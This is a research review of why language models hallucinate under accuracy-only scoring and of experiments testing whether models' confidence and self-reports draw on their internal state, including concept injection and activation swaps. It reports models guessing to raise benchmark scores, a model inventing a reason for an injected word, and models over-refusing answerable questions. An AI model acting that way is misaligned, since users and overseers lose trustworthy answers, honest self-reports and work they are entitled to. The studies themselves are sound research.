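In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in two stages why language models confidently invent answers, starting with the initial training, in which a model learns to imitate text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only by having seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model will complete sentences about them with plausible dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model that imitates the text well should invent birthdays at least about 20% of the time, even if the text contains no errors.

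The second stage is evaluation. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who choose among models by their scores will therefore tend to choose those that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

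Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected accuracy is 64% if it guesses and 60% if it declines to answer the questions it doesn't know. Guessing looks better by accuracy, although it produces an average of 36 errors and declining produces none.

A penalty for errors removes this advantage. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

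p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, the score for declining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the penalty therefore has to be

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the other would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can set its confidence threshold for answering.

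### Testing the incentive argument

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple check in which the model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and declines otherwise. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

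| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check gives the system a crude version of semantic entropy, but it misses errors when the system judges that both attempts agree. As the last column shows, a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave after judging its attempts to agree were wrong.

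The researchers then told the models, without the check, that declining would earn partial credit equivalent to a penalty of 1 for errors. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Declining at random would have moved these scores towards zero, so the additional refusals must have been mostly on questions the models would have got wrong. The models therefore had a signal of their own ignorance that they had not been fully using.

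At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage useful refusals. It does not show how much of the models' guessing came from such scoring, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different grading. A better grading rule also cannot give a model a signal that it does not know an answer if that signal is missing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside tests, users rarely say how serious a mistake would be.

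### Rewarding calibration during training

Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers, often uses the same all-or-nothing grading. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

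If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model states q = p. The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. Without the first term, a model could earn the highest possible reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on familiar and new kinds of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Liu and colleagues describe a related method that adds a reward for how accurately the model judges its own performance. The method consistently made stated confidence follow internal uncertainty more closely.

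Other kinds of training can have side effects on calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences seemed poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all the model's probabilities more or less extreme, largely fixed this, so the training had apparently distorted how extreme the probabilities were more than their order. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. Rewarding refusals too heavily makes models decline questions they could have answered, because declining lets them avoid every penalty.

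Another approach is to train the model to state a confidence that matches how consistently it answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this on Gemma 3 4B. Its planned test gave a negative result, and the method worked only in later work outside the plan. Even if such training succeeded completely, the model would still state high confidence in wrong answers that it gave consistently.

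## Whether a model's reports about itself draw on its own state

When a model replies "I'm not sure" to a question about a village school's first headmistress, it may have tried and failed to retrieve a name. Or it may only have learned in training that questions about obscure local facts usually get wrong answers, just as a person can predict that a stranger won't know the name.

A model's doubt may come from introspection or only from the wording of the question. These two accounts mostly predict the same replies, because models usually can't answer obscure questions. Their predictions differ when two models know different things, since doubt that comes only from the wording should be the same in both. Kadavath and colleagues found a difference in confidence between two models trained on different text, but it was small. The predictions also differ if researchers change a model's internal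 state and leave the question alone, since only a report that draws on that state will change.

### Criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four criteria a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. The last column of the table applies them to the reply about the headmistress.

| Criterion | Requirement | How "I'm not sure" could fail it |
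|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model does know the name |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The model expresses doubt about every village school |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | The model has just written three different surnames and infers its doubt from them |
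| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in this state before it describes it | The state only makes the words "not sure" more likely |

Some true statements fail these criteria. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training has not inspected its own design. If researchers make a model more likely to say "love" while asking what it is thinking about, it may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then add "love". The answer is correct, but the model had not registered anything about its own state before it produced the word.

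The features for familiar and unfamiliar names are a harder case. According to Lindsey, the mechanism that judges whether a model knows a name seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A refusal that depends on this mechanism draws on the model's state, but it reflects whether the name is familiar rather than the result of trying to retrieve the fact.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

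To test for grounding, Lindsey changed the state of several Claude models directly. For a word such as "bread", the procedure records the model's state just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average state for other words. Adding the resulting vector to the model's state in another conversation pushes the model towards that concept, even though the text does not mention it. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether it detected one.

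A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement protects internality by excluding reports that the model could have inferred from its own output. In one failed trial, for example, the model denied any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then claimed to have detected something.

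Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Other released Claude models succeeded less often. None of the nine released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. None of the base models, which have had no chat training, detected injections more often than it gave false alarms.

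A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. If half the trials contained an injection, only about 56% of its "no" answers would be right.

Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". When the prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it did not need to claim an injection to talk about the injected concept, but it still detected 18% of the injections.

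Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier states when they are not asked to introspect. The researcher put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When the researcher also injected the concept of bread into the model's state before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model apparently compared the word with its own earlier state, and changing that state was enough to make its report false.

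### What the input alone can predict

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not yet establish introspection. They say the test must require *privileged access*, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the text the model received. The report must also come from *second-order computation*, which represents something about the model's own processing.

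Singh and colleagues first examined experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model reads sentences about everyday behaviour, each with a label computed from the model's own internal state, and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Models can do this, but they may not need access to their state to do it, because a simple classifier did as well or better using only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. When Singh and colleagues used labels that were still computed from the state but were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

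The same weakness appeared in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which the prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the original belief and the prompt's claim each appeared in the model's internal state, sorted these strengths into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about its original belief and 54% about the claim in the prompt. A classifier that received only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the model scored 48% and 42%, and the classifier 57% and 50%.

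Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common a name is. The rival account explains "I'm not sure" in the same way. If the familiarity of the names predicts what happens inside the model, the model can report its state accurately without examining it. The comparison shows that these tasks can be solved without privileged access, though the models might still have it.

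Song, Hu and Mahowald examined in 2025 whether models can introspect about their knowledge of language, and their result was more directly negative. As Lindsey describes their argument, a model predicts another model's outputs better the more alike the two are, and every model is most like itself. Suppose a model predicts its own outputs correctly 80% of the time and a near-twin's 78% of the time. If similarity alone would produce that two-point difference, it is not evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own outputs no better than similarity would explain.

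According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five attributes, such as the features of a flat, using random weights that never appeared in the training text. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the trained model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Before this training, the model's answers correlated at only 0.10, so the weights were hard to guess from the questions alone.

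Even this model may have been recalling a stored fact about its preferences, without observing how it made any particular choice. A model could likewise have stored the fact that it is generally bad at village history. That fact would be about the model itself, but it would not show whether the model had retrieved a name this time.

### Injected concepts and manipulated prompts

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the text contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, a model that detects injections would give the same answers as one that detects any unusual state.

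They added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but included lines in the prompt such as "You are obsessed with [concept]." The table shows how often three open models reported an injection when the only alternative was to report nothing. These figures count any report of an injection, even if the model did not name the concept, which Lindsey's success rates required.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt manipulated |
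|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often when the prompt was manipulated as when a concept had been injected. This is weaker evidence against the model's ability to detect injections than it seems, because the model had no other way to report that something was pushing it towards a topic. Adding "prompt manipulation" as a third answer makes the test fairer. Llama 3.1 70B, which had detected injections well in the two-answer version, responded as follows to one wording of the three-answer version.

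| What the researchers did | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injection | Model reports a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Singh and colleagues correctly conclude that the model cannot reliably tell the two interventions apart, since it described real injections as manipulated prompts almost as often as it identified them. But it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when the prompt was manipulated, so it could distinguish them to some extent. It also missed 55% of the manipulations, even though the evidence was in the text it was given. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the model handles the task rather than from its access to its own state. These experiments did not test Claude, whose internal state researchers outside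 Anthropic cannot change.

The condition of second-order computation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever numbers in the state are unusually large. Its reports could be very accurate, but the rule would be no more introspective than a thermostat. The procedural sense of metacognition is less demanding, since a general alarm that reads the state and changes the report already gives the system access to a signal. Such an alarm would not show whether it was triggered by ignorance, an odd prompt or a vector that a researcher added.

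### Tracing a report through the network

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) answers part of this criticism. The researchers gave three open models a prompt with ten labelled positions, injected a concept at one position or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". The text was the same every time, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw conclusions from anything it had already written. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help it choose among ten positions.

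| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The averages are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Results also varied widely with how the positions were labelled. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials.

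The models located random vectors of the same size less often than chance would predict. A detector that responds only to the size of a change, like the imaginary rule, therefore cannot explain the results. Writing the concept's name in the text at one of the positions, without an injection, did not lead the models to pick that position.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the report. They examined *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and found two groups that affect the report. About 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, or about 3 to 4% of all heads, influence whether the model reports any position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influence which position it reports.

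The researchers tested this division by mixing recordings from different runs. They combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the router heads still supplied one. A model can therefore contain the information but fail to report it because another component blocks the report.

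Macar and colleagues had earlier found a similar arrangement, in which some features produce "no" by default until evidence of an injection suppresses them, much as known names suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The dispute has narrowed to whether detecting an anomaly in one's own state counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that it does, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the anomaly as a fact about its own processing. Such a representation should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, and the model should use it, for instance to hedge its answers. The September study tested only one kind of change and one kind of report, so it does not settle whether the gate heads represent anomalies in this way.

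### Training a model to report its own workings

Injected concepts never occur in normal use. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) instead asked models about ordinary internal events that an observer can check exactly. Proprioception is the human sense of where one's limbs are. Ordinary training gives a model no feedback on these internal events, so Geiping trained models to report them, computing each correct answer from the model's state at that moment.

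The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, is a *mixture of experts*. In most layers, a small router sends each token to a few of 32 subnetworks, called experts. One question asked which expert the router had ranked highest for a certain word. Another asked for the entropy of the model's prediction after a word, a measure of how unsure the model was of the next token. A third asked for the *decision depth*, which is the logit lens's prediction depth and a partial counterpart to settling time.

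For comparison, a lookup table gave the most frequent answer in training for the same token and kind of question. The last column shows how often the trained model was right when the lookup table was wrong.

| Question | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model, where the table is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| Entropy of the next token | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
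| Decision depth | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% | 34.0% |

The model did far better than the table on experts and entropy. On decision depth it was hardly better overall, so most of its apparent success there needs no access to its own state. It did correctly answer a third of the questions that the table got wrong, but it could have done so by using the surrounding sentence, while the table uses only the token in question. Comparing the model with a classifier that uses the whole text, like those of Singh and colleagues, would show how much of the remaining success requires access to its state.

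Rounding errors allow a stricter test of whether the reports draw on the model's state. When two experts are almost tied, these errors may lead the router to choose one if the computer processes a text alone and the other if it processes several texts together. The words are identical, so the model can only tell from its state which expert came first. The trained model usually named one of the two, but it was effectively guessing which. When Geiping forced larger changes in routing, the model's accuracy stayed significantly above chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one. The reports therefore seem to follow the state roughly but miss its smallest differences.

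The entropy result is the most relevant to whether a model can report its own ignorance, because it shows that a model can learn to put a signal of its uncertainty into words. But a model can be unsure of the next word because there are several ways to phrase a fact it knows, so it could accurately report high entropy even when it knows the answer.

### Changing the signal while keeping the question

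The same test applies to "I'm not sure", which expresses self-knowledge only if the report changes when the internal signal is changed and the question stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues ran this test on refusals by strengthening and removing the features for unknown names.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's stated confidence draws on its own state. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer. They focused on the line break directly after the answer. The model has not yet reached the request for a rating at that point, so any confidence signal there must have arisen without one.

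Researchers took the model's state at the line break for a question it was unconfident about and put it in the same place for a question it was confident about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than those of control swaps between two equally confident trials. Swapping the states at the next token had no such effect.

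Another experiment replaced the answer with an average of many answers, so that the model could no longer judge it. The model's confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original state at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.

These experiments are good evidence that stated confidence draws on an internal signal. Six measures of token probability together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break accounted for 38%. When Kumaran and colleagues changed the state where the model begins its answer, its confidence did not change. Gemma seems to evaluate the finished answer through a partly separate process, which Pasquali and colleagues argued a betting network requires.

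Internality is less clear. The state at the line break gets its information from the answer's tokens, and a transformer processes the same tokens in the same way whoever wrote them. Gemma would therefore be just as confident in "Canberra" if a person had typed it in the same place. The evaluation happens inside the model and uses its own knowledge, but it concerns the written answer and need not contain any record of how the model found it. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

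### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's refusals depend on its own confidence or on features of the question. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. The earlier probability predicted which questions the model would decline about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant documents, or the question's wording and topic did. The measure of wording used only ten numbers per question, so it may have missed cues that a model can use.

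The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model did not use this signal well. It declined 57% of the questions, and judging by its first attempts, it would have got roughly 60% of those right.

The researchers also changed the signal in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of 500 questions when they added a "low confidence" vector to its state, and 7.0% when they added the opposite vector. The questions were the same, so their wording cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers made the vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where it had little preference. The vector may therefore reflect willingness to answer as well as confidence that the answer is right.

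The accuracy figures fit this suspicion. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the few questions it answered in the cautious condition and on 53.7% of the many it answered in the bold one. The additional answers were right about half the time, nearly as often as the others. The vector controlled how often Gemma declined, but Gemma was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. The features for unknown names are cleaner evidence of a signal of ignorance, because Ferrando and colleagues found them by comparing what the model knew, not whether it refused.

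### Reports that change without the signal

A model's report can also change when its internal signal does not. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks. Prompts that conveyed an attitude raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its correlation with their internal probabilities. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect those probabilities did not significantly change average stated confidence or the correlation. If these models have access to the probabilities, a direct instruction is not enough to make their reports draw on them.

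Some small models state nearly 100% confidence whatever the question, so their reports can vary little with their internal state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* calls this a readout failure, because the entropy of the same models' predictions separates right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does. The models therefore have a signal of their ignorance that their reports don't reflect.

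None of these experiments used a looped language model, so none compared stated confidence with the model's own settling. A direct test would be to disturb a looped model's state so that it settled later but on the same answer, and then ask the model how confident it was. One reason to expect no effect is that a state at a fixed point is the same whether it took five passes or fifty to get there, so the model could report slow settling only if it kept some trace of the earlier passes.
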